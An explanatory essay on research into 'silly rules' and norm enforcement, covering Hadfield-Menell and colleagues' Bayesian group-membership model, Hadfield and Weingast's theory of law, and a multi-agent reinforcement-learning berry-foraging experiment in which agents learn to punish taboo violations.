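# How reinforcement-learning agents learn sanctions and norms from arbitrary "silly rules"

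## Rules, sanctions and agents that learn from reward

A silly rule, such as a dress code, is a rule that people enforce even though breaking it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, named such rules and argued that they benefit groups because whenever someone breaks one, onlookers can see whether the group still punishes rule-breaking. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, then added a silly rule to a simulated world in which software agents forage for berries. The agents learned to punish violations, and to stop committing them, faster and more stably than agents in a world with only a useful rule.

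These agents use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. They have no built-in respect for rules, or even a built-in concept of a rule. Can agents that pursue only their own reward learn that a group enforces its rules, and why would a pointless rule help them learn this? Most people would probably expect a pointless rule to make learning harder, since it adds to the list of rules to learn.

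### Sanctions, norms and silly rules

A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another in response to what the other did. It can be as light as a disapproving look or as heavy as expulsion from the group. Often the victim imposes it, as when a customer stops buying from a shop that cheated her. Third-party punishment is a sanction by someone the violation did not harm, as when the customer's neighbour, whom the shop has always treated well, stops buying there too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard third-party punishment as the distinctive feature of human groups, because it lets a group deter acts that victims could never deter by themselves.

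A norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group maintains through sanctions. Everyone in a town may carry an umbrella when it rains, but this is not a norm if nobody would scold someone for going without one.

An important rule is one whose observance directly affects welfare, such as a speed limit, which lowers other drivers' risk of a crash. A silly rule has no such direct effect, but people still punish those who break it. If a woman goes out without the head covering that her community expects, bystanders may take offence and punish her, even though her bare head leaves nobody materially worse off. A silly rule may still benefit a group indirectly, and according to the theory it does.

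Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important when one agent's compliance benefits *other* agents. But in the berry world of Köster and colleagues, the important rule forbids a poisonous food and protects the agent that would eat it. The definition used here refers to "anyone's welfare", which covers both cases.

### Arrow-making among the Awá

People seldom notice the silly rules they live by, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took their main example from a distant people, the Awá, who are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows, which are 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, depending on the owner's height. They use only dark feathers. They smoke the shaft, point and feathers over a grill, then keep the arrows warm in smoke unless they store them in bundles in the rafters of a hut.

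Smoke might improve the arrow by hardening and straightening the shaft. Smoking the feathers seems to do nothing, and warming an arrow doesn't make it fly better. The men also make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

The Awá's treatment of the one man who makes his arrows differently suggests that the useless steps in their arrow-making are rules, not just habits. His arrows are 2.3 metres long and carry brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only one who does not socialise with the rest of the village. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a machine that has to learn arrow-making by watching the Awá. If it learned what arrows are for and left out every step that does not help them fly, it would make good arrows but break the group's rules.

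"Silly" is an outsider's word for these rules. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and the feathers belong on the headbands and bracelets that women make for men to wear in religious rituals. The Awá also connect fire and cooking with masculinity and the divine. Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal (2010), the anthropologists who did the fieldwork, concluded in *Ontology of the self and material culture* that neither function nor symbolism alone explains the arrows, which they see as inseparable from being an Awá man.

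That explanation differs from the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were looking for, and the case cannot show which is right. It is good evidence that a group can enforce a rule with no practical function, but it does not show what the group gains from doing so. Even the evidence of enforcement concerns only one man. The ethnographers described his arrows as "another sign" that he had lost his Awá-ness, so he may have drifted away from the village before he took up strange arrows.

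### Who labels the act and who punishes it

The theory behind both the 2018 and the 2020 papers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who co-wrote each of them, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. They wanted to explain how a society can have law without police. In *What is Law?* (2011; journal version 2012), they separate a classification scheme, the shared labelling of acts as punishable or not, from enforcement, which means recognising a violator and delivering the sanction. Modern states tend to combine the two, but in Hadfield and Weingast's model ordinary members of the society do all the enforcing.

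The model has one seller and two buyers. In each period the seller can deliver properly, at a cost *c*, or cheat a buyer and save that cost. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade in the next period. The seller discounts future profit by a factor δ between 0 and 1. At a price *P*, cheating one buyer is profitable if only that buyer boycotts and *c* is greater than δ*P*/(1 + δ). It is unprofitable if both buyers boycott and *c* is less than 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ). Hadfield and Weingast study the cases between these two limits, where a boycott deters cheating only if both buyers join it.

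For example, if the price is 10, the cost of proper delivery is 5.5 and δ is 0.9, an honest seller earns 17.1 over two periods. A seller who cheats one buyer and loses only that buyer's next purchase earns 18.55. If the other buyer leaves too, the cheating seller earns only 14.5. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if the buyer who wasn't cheated also stops buying.

Getting that buyer to act is hard for two reasons. First, the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, because each judges deliveries by private standards that the other cannot observe. They need a common scheme that both can consult and each knows the other consults. Second, a buyer who joins a boycott gives up a useful purchase. Hadfield and Weingast answer that the unharmed buyer punishes to show that she still supports the arrangement. If she let a violation pass, the others would infer that joint punishment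 had ended, and she would lose its protection when she was cheated herself. Once everybody expects punishment, the seller avoids the acts that bring a boycott, even without a conscience.

The common scheme will rarely match either buyer's private standards exactly. As Hadfield and Weingast (2014) explain in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, a buyer will support it as long as it deters enough of what she minds to make the boycotts worthwhile for her. This leaves room for silly rules, because a member can help enforce a label she finds pointless if the scheme as a whole is worth keeping.

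Medieval Iceland came close to this division of labour, and Hadfield and Weingast return to it repeatedly. From about 930 to 1264 the island had a legislature and a developed system of courts but no organised executive (Gogłoza 2020, *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth*). An official called the Lawspeaker recited the laws in public. The surviving lawbooks, translated as *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás*, required him to get through all of them in three summers, and a new law lapsed if he left it out. Panels of 36 jurors decided whether an accused man was guilty. The law fixed the penalty, and the accuser who won the case had to carry it out himself.

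So the labels came from the centre, but private people enforced them. Many of these enforcers were victims, which makes Iceland an imperfect example of third-party punishment. But a victim too weak to pursue a powerful opponent could transfer the case to a chieftain, who took it on for profit or influence. Full outlawry, the heaviest penalty, also involved people with no part in the quarrel, because helping an outlaw was an offence. Gogłoza warns that the main manuscripts date from about 1260 to 1280, when Norwegian rule was replacing the old order, and that they may partly record what their compilers wanted the law to be.

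### Learning from reward

Hadfield and Weingast's buyers are rational and know the scheme from the start. They understand what a boycott does and can work out what others will conclude from it. A reinforcement-learning agent starts with none of this. At each time step it receives an observation, which in the berry world is a small image of its surroundings, and chooses an action such as moving left or turning round. The world then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero.

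The agent's policy gives a probability for each available action, based on what the agent observes. In the berry experiment, a neural network computes these probabilities. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

"More reward" means reward over time. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

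where *r*ₜ is the reward *t* steps from now and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. It plays the same part as δ does for the seller. Discounting makes distant consequences count for less, and how much less depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.99, a loss of one point a hundred steps from now weighs about as much as a loss of 0.37 points today. At γ = 0.9 it weighs next to nothing.

The second and usually worse difficulty with distant consequences is credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss. If an agent falls ill after eating thirty berries, any of them could be the cause. People face the same problem. Köster and colleagues give the example of Latin American groups who add a handful of ash when cooking maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that causes diarrhoea, dermatitis and dementia and can be fatal.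 The cooks generally cannot explain the practice except as tradition. It would have been hard for any one cook to discover the link, because the illness develops slowly and has many possible causes.

A norm can stand in for that discovery. If neighbours scold the cook within minutes of her leaving out the ash, she has a reason to add it. Likewise, in the berry experiment, the poison takes effect only after a delay, but punishment for eating the poisonous berry can follow almost at once, which makes a hard credit-assignment problem easier. The learner still cannot tell from the sanction alone whether the rule is important or silly, because a scolding for leaving out the ash feels just like a scolding for stirring with the wrong hand.

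This gets harder when several agents learn at once. Formally, they are in a partially observable Markov game. Each agent sees only part of the world and collects its own reward, and the agents' simultaneous actions jointly determine what happens next. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it keeps changing as they learn, and an act that once went unpunished may later be punished.

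Agents learn to comply with rules last, if at all. Before an agent can punish anyone, it must learn to interpret the image, move and aim. Until enough agents can do that, breaking a rule brings no penalty, so agents have no reason to stop.

Köster and colleagues took on an easier task than Hadfield and Weingast did. Their simulation fixes which berries are taboo and rewards agents for punishing real violators. The agents have to learn to recognise violators, punish them and avoid becoming violators, but they do not have to invent a norm or find a reason to punish when doing so lowers their own reward. A positive result can therefore show that reward-seeking agents learn to follow and enforce rules they are given, but not that they can create such rules.

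### Information or practice

The 2018 and 2020 papers give different reasons why a silly rule might help, and the difference is easy to miss because both use the word "legibility". The term comes from robotics, where it means how easily an observer can tell what another agent is trying to do.

In the 2018 account, silly rules help members of a group learn how many others would step in if someone broke an important rule. Members need to know this because staying in the group is worthwhile only if enough others would. Waiting for an important case is risky, since a member who turns out to have no defenders suffers the harm. Seeing whether people enforce a silly rule gives the same evidence about them when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.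 The agents already know the rules, and those who punish already know how, so none has to learn a skill.

In 2020, Köster and colleagues proposed that a silly rule helps agents by giving them practice at enforcement, an idea they took up again in 2022. Their agents start out unable to recognise a violator or hit one. Adding a taboo on harmless berries produces more violators, which gives the agents more chances to learn. Violators look the same to other agents and are punished the same way whichever taboo they broke, so skill gained on harmless berries should carry over to poisonous ones.

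If silly rules work by informing members about one another's reliability, they should help most when members are unsure of one another, even in a group of expert punishers, and should only hinder the group when everyone already knows how reliable the others are. If they work by giving agents practice at punishing, they should help while agents are still learning and stop helping once the agents punish competently. Köster and colleagues found the advantage in the middle stages of learning, which fits the practice account. Under either account, the benefit of the extra rule has to outweigh its drawbacks, whether those are effort spent on enforcement, good food left uneaten or punishments that hit the wrong agent.

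## A model of group members who watch for enforcement

In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a mathematical model of the idea that silly rules inform people about one another. In the model, each member of a group must repeatedly decide whether to stay or leave, without knowing how many of the others would defend her.

Hadfield (2018), in *We're going to live in a world of bots*, explained the idea to newspaper readers with the example of email sign-offs. In many offices people end messages with "best regards" or "cordially", and colleagues may criticise or shun anyone who doesn't. Someone who sees how colleagues treat such lapses can judge whether they would also enforce the rule that people keep their promises.

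### One round

The group has a fixed set of rules that all its members know. In every round, the model randomly pairs each member with another and picks the rule that applies to their meeting. A scofflaw then has a chance to break that rule. One member of the pair is the victim and the other is the bystander. Breaking the rule harms the victim if the rule is important. The scofflaw comes from outside the group, which keeps the mathematics simpler.

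Every member is either a punisher, who always punishes violations as a bystander, or a non-punisher, who never does. Members don't switch types. The share of punishers in the group is θ, which members have to estimate.

At the start of a round, each member decides whether to take part. Those who take part meet their partners, and the punishers among them give up a small amount of payoff, *c*, to signal that they will punish violations. The partners see these signals before they learn who is the victim, who is the bystander and whether the rule is silly or important. The scofflaw complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise.

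| Rule | Bystander | Scofflaw | Victim's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Important | Punisher | Complies | +1 |
| Important | Non-punisher | Violates | −1 |
| Silly | Punisher | Complies | 0 |
| Silly | Non-punisher | Violates | 0 |

For example, a passing trader might be tempted to give Ana short weight while Ben looks on. If Ben is a punisher, the trader deals honestly and Ana gains 1; otherwise, the trader cheats her and she loses 1. If the rule only requires the trader to take off his hat, Ana neither gains nor loses, but she still learns whether Ben is a punisher.

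The outcome depends on Ben, the bystander, because a victim's punishment has no effect unless the bystander joins in, much like the cheated buyer's boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model. The scofflaw knows when the bystander will join in and complies in those cases, so nobody carries out an effective punishment. Members learn from the signals, unlike the office worker in the email example, who learns from what happens to people who have broken a rule.

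The printed payoff equations conflict with this description. In the bystander's equation, a punisher *gains* *c* and a non-punisher loses it, but in the prose, a punisher loses *c* and a non-punisher loses nothing. The version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2019 has the same conflict. The prose is the better guide, because only a loss to punishers can explain why a higher *c* drives members out of groups with many silly rules in the simulations. On this reading, a punisher loses *c* in every round, since she signals before she knows her role. However, one sentence of the paper mentions this loss only for bystanders, which would halve it.

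### Beliefs and the decision to leave

A member's belief about θ is a beta distribution with two parameters that act as counts, α for punishers and β for non-punishers. She estimates the chance that the next bystander is a punisher as α/(α + β). Each partner who signals adds 1 to α, and each partner who doesn't adds 1 to β.

The starting tally determines how easily she changes her mind. If she starts at 30:20, she estimates θ at 0.6 with as much confidence as if she had already met 50 people, so meeting one non-punisher lowers her estimate only to 30/51, or 0.59. If she starts at 1.2:0.8, she also estimates θ at 0.6, but with only as much confidence as if she had met two people, so meeting one non-punisher lowers her estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4.

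A member who leaves the group gets 0 from then on. Ignoring the payoff lost to signalling, staying is better than leaving if more than half of the bystanders are punishers. When the share of punishers, θ, is 0.6, the victim in an important interaction has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A member is the victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 to her on average. At θ = 0.4, it is worth −0.1.

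A member may do better to stay even after her estimate drops below one half, because by staying she learns more about the group. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing. *Pervasive Spurious Normativity*, an earlier paper by Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell, had already treated the choice of whether to join a community this way. The 2018 model has one risky option, staying, and one safe option, leaving, so the problem reduces to choosing when to leave. A member who leaves never returns, because she observes nothing outside the group. Her tally stays the same, so leaving remains her best choice.

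As a result, a member of a bad group who happens to meet several punishers stays, meets more people and discovers her error. But a member of a good group who happens to meet several non-punishers may leave and never find out that she was wrong. Silly rules reduce this danger by letting her meet more people before staying to learn more stops being worthwhile.

### Density and the two propositions

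Density, *d*, is the share of interactions that silly rules govern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added silly interactions without removing any important ones. They call the time in which a member of a group without silly rules has one interaction, an important one, a timestep. With silly rules, a timestep contains 1/(1 − *d*) interactions, so a member of a group with density 0.9 has ten, of which one is important on average.

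If more interactions fit into the same time, less time passes between one and the next, and members should discount less from one to the next. Proposition 1 gives the right adjustment. If γ is the discount factor in a group without silly rules, the factor at density *d* has to be

γ_*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ)

for members to expect the same discounted reward from important interactions at every density. With γ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.9, the adjusted factor is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

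The proof compares a member's expected total payoff with and without silly rules. Let *E* be the expected payoff of an important interaction. Without silly rules, a member who stays forever expects *E* + γ*E* + γ²*E* + …, which equals *E*/(1 − γ), or 10*E* when γ is 0.9. With silly rules, only a share 1 − *d* of the interactions yields *E*, so the total is (1 − *d*)*E*/(1 − γ_*d*). At density 0.9 that is 0.1*E*/0.01, again 10*E*. Setting the two totals equal and solving for γ_*d* gives the formula.

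By Proposition 2, if signalling is free, the value of perfect information falls to zero as density approaches 1. This value is how much higher a member's expected payoff would be if she knew θ exactly than if she had to learn it by taking part.

Suppose a member thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, and γ is 0.9. Staying forever is worth 1 in the good group and −1 in the bad one. If she knew θ before choosing, she would stay in the good group and leave the bad one, for an expected value of 0.5. If she had to choose permanently now, she could expect only 0. A member who can watch before deciding can expect more than 0 but less than 0.5, and the proposition implies that a high enough density brings this value arbitrarily close to 0.5.

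Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this using a crude strategy in which the member stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) rounds whatever happens and then decides once whether to remain. The best strategy must do at least as well, so they only need to show that the crude one does almost as well as knowing θ from the start. As density approaches 1, the number of rounds grows without limit, so her estimate of θ becomes exact. The expected number of important interactions in those rounds is (1 − *d*)/√(1 − *d*) = √(1 − *d*), which shrinks to zero, so she risks almost nothing while she learns.

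At a density of 0.9999, for instance, she watches 100 rounds and expects only 0.01 important rounds among them. If θ is either 0.6 or 0.4, she chooses correctly about 98% of the time after 100 observations, so she can expect about 0.48 of the possible 0.5. At a density of 0.99, she watches only ten rounds under the same strategy and can expect about 0.23.

A density of 0.9999 means 9,999 silly interactions for every important one, so the proposition describes an extreme that no real group is likely to reach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more broadly that more silly rules are always better when signalling is free. This is plausible, since free information can't hurt a member who uses it well, but they prove it only for the limit.

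### What signalling costs

When signalling reduces a punisher's payoff by *c*, it does so in silly interactions too, where she has nothing to gain. In one timestep she has one important interaction on average, worth 0.1 to her at θ = 0.6, and loses *c* a total of 1/(1 − *d*) times. The table shows her net payoff per timestep.

| Density | Interactions per timestep | Net gain at *c* = 0.02 | Net gain at *c* = 0.0005 |
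| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.0995 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

At *c* = 0.02, a punisher in a group with density 0.9 spends 0.2 per timestep to gain 0.1, so she would do better to leave even if she knew for certain that 60% of the others were punishers. At *c* = 0.0005, she spends only 0.005. She breaks even at a density of 0.8 when *c* = 0.02 and at 0.995 when *c* = 0.0005. If *c* applied only when she was a bystander, then at *c* = 0.02 she would break even at a density of 0.9 and lose at 0.95.

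Only punishers lose reward by signaling, so a signal that takes away too much reward drives out the members the group depends on. If 20 punishers leave a group of 60 punishers and 40 non-punishers, half of the remaining 80 members are punishers. If one more punisher leaves, everyone else loses by staying.

### Three kinds of group

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. They counted a group as surviving as long as it had at least two members.

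The first simulations used stable groups, in which 60% of members were punishers and everyone started from a tally of 30:20, as if after long experience. With that tally, a member sees only about an 8% chance that punishers are in the minority. The simulations combined 20 signalling costs with 20 densities of silly rules (40, according to the chart's caption). At a signalling cost of *c* = 0.02, the densest groups collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest silly rules kept their size throughout. As the cost fell, denser groups also survived. Silly rules gave these members information they hardly needed, and the punishers bore the signalling cost.

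In the model, silly rules help only when members are unsure. A stable group whose members trust one another does at least as well without them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents, cites the 2018 paper in describing silly rules as "essential to the stability of the normative system", which is a stronger claim than the model supports.

To create such doubt, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the punishers at 60% but reset every member's tally to 1.2:0.8. Members still correctly expected 60% of the others to be punishers, but they now saw about a 36% chance that punishers were in the minority. When signalling reduced members' payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups with density 0.9 survived 250 timesteps, and these groups had about 50 members on average. Even the surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before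 stabilising.

Silly rules make a large difference within the first timestep. In a group without them, a member meets one partner, and there is a 40% chance that this partner is a non-punisher and her estimate falls to 0.4. At that estimate, she expects to lose 0.1 by meeting another partner. In a group with density 0.9, a member meets ten partners in the same timestep. If she stays for all ten, there is an 83% chance that her estimate ends up above one half. If her estimate is 0.4, she expects to lose only 0.01 by meeting another partner, plus 0.0005 if she has to signal.

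Still, silly rules did not fully protect these groups. Membership was worthwhile at the start, and the only change was that people had become less sure of one another. Yet a quarter of the dense groups disappeared, and the average group shrank by about half.

In the last set of simulations, the members' doubts were justified, because only 40% of them were punishers and each member lost 0.1 per timestep on average by staying. Members again started from 1.2:0.8. With *c* at 0.0005, most of the dense groups collapsed within a few timesteps, and the others took much longer. After five timesteps, a member of a group with density 0.9 has had 50 meetings, and the chance that her estimate is above one half is only about 10%. A member of a group without silly rules has had five meetings by then, and the chance is about 32%.

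Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the dense groups more adaptable because their members stop losing sooner. That description depends on members having somewhere safe to go. In the model, members can leave without penalty, and those who stay can't repair the group, for example by persuading bystanders to help. A faster collapse might be no improvement for people who can't easily leave their society.

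The simulations also do not explain where silly rules come from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the density of silly rules in each group, and no group in the model invents a rule, drops one or copies one from a neighbour. They write that all human societies are likely to develop silly rules, "for good functional reasons". The results make it plausible that groups with silly rules that impose little burden would outlast others in unsettled times, but that only partly explains how such rules arise.

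### Extra meetings, extra costs

The advantage of silly rules depends heavily on the assumption that silly interactions come on top of important ones. If silly interactions replaced important ones, a member of a group with density 0.9 would have only a tenth as many important interactions. With γ = 0.9 and 60% punishers, staying forever would be worth 0.1 to her instead of 1, before subtracting what she loses by signalling. Her only benefit would be less risk while she learned. She would not learn any faster, because she sees one signal per interaction whichever rule applies.

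The assumption is more realistic for some rules than for others. A passer-by can see at a glance whether someone is wearing a head covering, but the useless steps in the Awá's arrow-making must take time from other activities.

That time does not appear in the model. In her newspaper article, Hadfield says that silly rules help if they are easy to enforce *and follow*, but the model includes only the cost of signalling. Only the scofflaws comply with the rules, and they are outsiders whose effort the model leaves out. A group whose own members had to wear the head coverings and smoke the feathers would need a larger benefit from its silly rules than the simulations suggest.

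The silly rule itself plays almost no part in the model. Punishers signal before anyone knows which rule applies, so a member gains only one more low-stakes meeting and one more signal from a silly interaction. She would learn just as much from a weekly gathering at which punishers wore a badge. The case for *rules* in particular has to come from outside the model, for instance from the observation that people break small rules all the time and others can easily see who objects.

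### Whether the signals can be trusted

A signal in a silly interaction is informative only because the same people enforce both silly and important rules. Köster and colleagues point out that the abstract set-up guarantees a strong connection between the two. The connection may be looser among people. For example, someone may enjoy scolding others about their clothes but look away when a neighbour is in danger.

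Suppose 60% of members would defend a victim, and 90% of these defenders and 60% of the other members enforce the dress code. Seeing Ben enforce it then raises the chance that he is a defender from 60% to only 69%, whereas in the model it would rise to 100%. If defenders and others enforced the dress code equally often, Ana would learn nothing about her safety no matter how many times she saw it enforced.

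Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that signals are honest, citing *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010). In that evolutionary model, members signal once, when the group forms, and then interact for 25 periods on average in the standard case. Bluffers, who signal but never punish, avoid the punishment that open non-punishers suffer in the first period. Bluffing is therefore advantageous unless signalling lowers a member's payoff by more than that punishment is expected to. To rule out bluffing, Boyd and colleagues set the loss from signalling equal to the loss from being punished.

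In the 2018 simulations, silly rules help when signaling lowers an agent's payoff by 0.0005 and a victim stands to lose 1. No agent in that model bluffs or has a reason to. But if a reputation as a punisher were valuable, such a small loss probably wouldn't deter bluffers. A loss large enough to deter them could make a dense group not worthwhile for its punishers, so there might be no level that both keeps signals honest and makes silly rules worth having.

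### Members who never change

No one in the model has a reason to be a punisher, either. A punisher loses *c* in every round and gets no benefit that a non-punisher doesn't also get. Hadfield and Weingast's unharmed buyer joined a boycott because she would otherwise lose the group's protection. Boyd and colleagues' punishers have a different reason. They act only if enough others have signalled, so in a group with exactly the required number, cooperation depends on each of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such incentives out by fixing each member's type.

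However, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) reports that people change how they punish after watching others do it. A bystander who scolds someone over a silly rule might therefore encourage others to punish, as well as showing that she is a punisher herself. Onlookers who see everyone ignore a silly rule might stop enforcing important ones. Silly rules could strengthen or weaken a group in these ways, which the model leaves out.

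Members also treat θ as constant, even though every departure can change it. They don't consider that punishers may be leaving because signalling has become too burdensome, or that their own departure might be enough to make the group collapse. They keep adding to their tallies, giving old meetings the same weight as recent ones.

This matters for the claim that dense groups adapt faster. In the simulation of a real fall, members lost their confidence when the group lost its punishers, as if someone had warned them. Suppose instead that a group has had 60% punishers for 200 timesteps when the share drops to 40% without warning. If its members started from 30:20, their average estimate falls below one half after another 250 timesteps at density 0, and after another 205 at density 0.9. Members of the dense group collect new evidence ten times as fast, but they also have ten times as much old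 evidence to outweigh.

So silly rules would speed up adaptation only a little in this model, unless members had reason to distrust their old impressions or gave more weight to recent ones. People may well do that. In a 2020 talk, summarised by the Schwartz Reisman Institute in *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Hadfield described members as asking whether the group is "still playing the game this way". Members who ask that are looking for change, whereas those in the model assume there is none.

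In the model, punishing is a single built-in action, and the scofflaw never misjudges a bystander. Members have no skill to learn, so they cannot gain from the other proposed benefit of silly rules, which is practice at enforcement.

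## The berry-foraging experiment and its group results

The agents in the berry experiment have to learn how to punish, along with nearly everything else that the members of the 2018 model can do from the start. Köster and colleagues first described the experiment in a 2020 preprint. The published version is Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, where "spurious normativity" means the enforcement of silly rules.

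Some groups of agents had no rules, some had a taboo on a poisonous berry, and some had taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, because other agents then punished them for it. Groups with both taboos earned more than groups with just the poisonous-berry taboo, but only in the middle of training.

### The berry world

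The world is a grid of 33 by 12 squares where berries of 24 colours grow. An agent eats a berry by moving onto its square. Berries grow back so quickly that agents hardly compete for them. Each agent sees the 15 by 15 squares around it, which is always less than half the grid. It can step, turn, or fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent.

Eating a berry normally earns an agent 4 points. Pink berries also earn 4 points, but they are poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 time steps later, and from then on every berry earns the agent only 1 point. Pink is the poisonous colour in every episode, but nothing in the image shows an agent that it is poisoned.

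Each run trains a population of 12 agents. Eight of them, chosen at random, take part in each 1,000-step episode. Each agent has its own neural network, which starts with random weights and learns only from that agent's experience, so agents influence one another only through their actions in the environment.

The network chooses actions and predicts future reward, and training favours actions that turn out better than predicted. It also has a recurrent layer, a form of memory that carries information from earlier steps.

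Köster and colleagues trained each population under one of three conditions:

- With no rules, nobody ever becomes marked, and punishing another agent always loses points.
- With the important rule, pink berries are taboo. An agent that eats one becomes marked at once, which means that it appears in a different colour to the others.
- With the silly rule, pink berries and one harmless colour are both taboo. Eating either produces the same mark.

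A successful hit removes the mark. Agents cannot see their own marks. Köster and colleagues explain in the published paper that this is because a violation exists in the eyes of those who observe it. A draft of that paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), gives a more practical reason. An agent that saw itself change colour on eating a pink berry would have a clue to which berry caused the mark.

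The researchers trained 15 populations with the important rule, 15 with the silly rule and 5 with no rules. Training lasted about a billion steps, equivalent to a million episodes.

Game theorists usually treat punishing as a single choice. Köster and colleagues, four of whom worked at DeepMind, explain in a summary for the company that they wanted a model in which agents have to practise before they can carry out that choice. To punish in the berry world, an agent has to notice a violator, get close, turn towards it and fire, which takes different moves every time.

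### What each act earns

| Event | Eater or target | Punisher | Whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy agent eats a berry | +4 | – | +4 |
| Poisoned agent eats a berry | +1 | – | +1 |
| Agent hits a marked agent | −35 | +15 | −20 |
| Agent hits an unmarked agent | −35 | −20 | −55 |

Any hit takes 35 points from the target and 20 from the punisher. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

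An agent that can't reliably tell marked agents from unmarked ones takes a risk when it fires. If *p* is the probability that the agent it hits is marked, it expects

15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 20

points. Firing therefore pays only if *p* is above 20/35, or about 57%. The published paper is inconsistent about whether a shot that hits nobody also loses the punisher 20 points. If it does, the 57% applies to all shots, including misses, and a punisher needs a better aim.

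Eating a harmless taboo berry is also risky. A healthy agent earns 4 points from the berry but loses 35 if eating it leads to a hit. If *q* is the probability of that hit, the berry is worth 4 − 35*q* points on average, so eating it lowers the agent's expected score once *q* is above 4/35, or about 11%. For a poisoned agent, which gets only 1 point from the berry, the limit is about 3%.

Both limits are probably too high, because an agent that passes up a taboo berry can usually eat another berry nearby and loses only the time it takes to get there. An already marked agent risks nothing more by eating a second taboo berry, since a single hit removes its mark. But it can't see its own mark, so it can't take advantage of this.

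How far an agent should chase a violator depends on how many points it would earn by eating instead. Suppose, here and in the examples that follow, that an agent eats one berry every five steps and that all colours are equally common. A healthy agent then earns 0.8 points per step, so a reward of 15 points justifies a chase of up to 18 steps. A poisoned agent earns only 0.2 points per step and could chase for almost 75 steps for the same reward, so it has more reason to become an enforcer.

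Every hit directly lowers the group's total reward, by the value of five healthy berries if it is correct and almost 14 if it is mistaken. Punishment can therefore raise the group's total reward only by changing what agents eat later.

A second taboo makes a beginner that hits others at random more likely to hit a marked agent. Agents forage badly early in training. If they eat one berry every 25 steps and hits are rare, agents with one taboo are marked about 51% of the time on average, and agents with two taboos about 71%. A beginner that hit others at random would lose points in the first group and gain them in the second. This difference would fade as agents forage better, because nearly everyone in either group would then be marked until somebody hit them.

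### Why agents don't learn from the poison

An agent that had learned the poison's effect would avoid pink berries. If it eats one at step 200, it loses 3 points on each of the 140 berries it eats after step 300, or 420 points in all. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Köster and colleagues used, that future loss is equivalent to about 22 points when the agent eats the pink berry, still much more than the 4 points it gains. Agents without rules therefore keep eating pink berries because they fail at credit assignment, not because they discount future losses too heavily.

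One reason is that the agent eats about 20 more berries, of about 14 different colours, in the 100 steps between the pink berry and its effect. Then some other berry earns 1 point when the agent's network predicted 4. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that most learning methods give more of the credit or blame to recent actions, even if a much earlier action was responsible. In the berry world, the blame falls on whatever the agent ate last. Over many episodes every colour gets some of the blame, so pink hardly stands out.

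Most of the pink berries an agent eats also do it no harm, because the agent is already poisoned. An agent that eats at random eats about eight pink berries per episode, and only the first reduces its later rewards. The agent has no direct way to tell that berry from the rest.

The training procedure makes the problem even harder because the network learns from sequences of 100 steps and the poison takes 100 steps to act. A pink berry and its effect therefore almost never appear in the same sequence. The network could still connect them through its prediction of future reward, but only if it kept the pink berry in memory until the end of the sequence and already predicted less reward for an agent that had eaten one.

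Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, studied this kind of problem in isolation. In one of their tasks, an agent could pick up a key, then collected apples for a while, and finally reached a door that only the key would open. A standard agent with a recurrent memory learned to take the key if the reward from the apples varied little between episodes. The more that reward varied, the worse the agent did, because the random variation obscured the effect of the key.

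In the berry world, a difference of five berries during the delay can change an agent's reward by up to 20 points. That is about as much as the discounted loss from the poison, so an agent needs a great many episodes to detect the loss.

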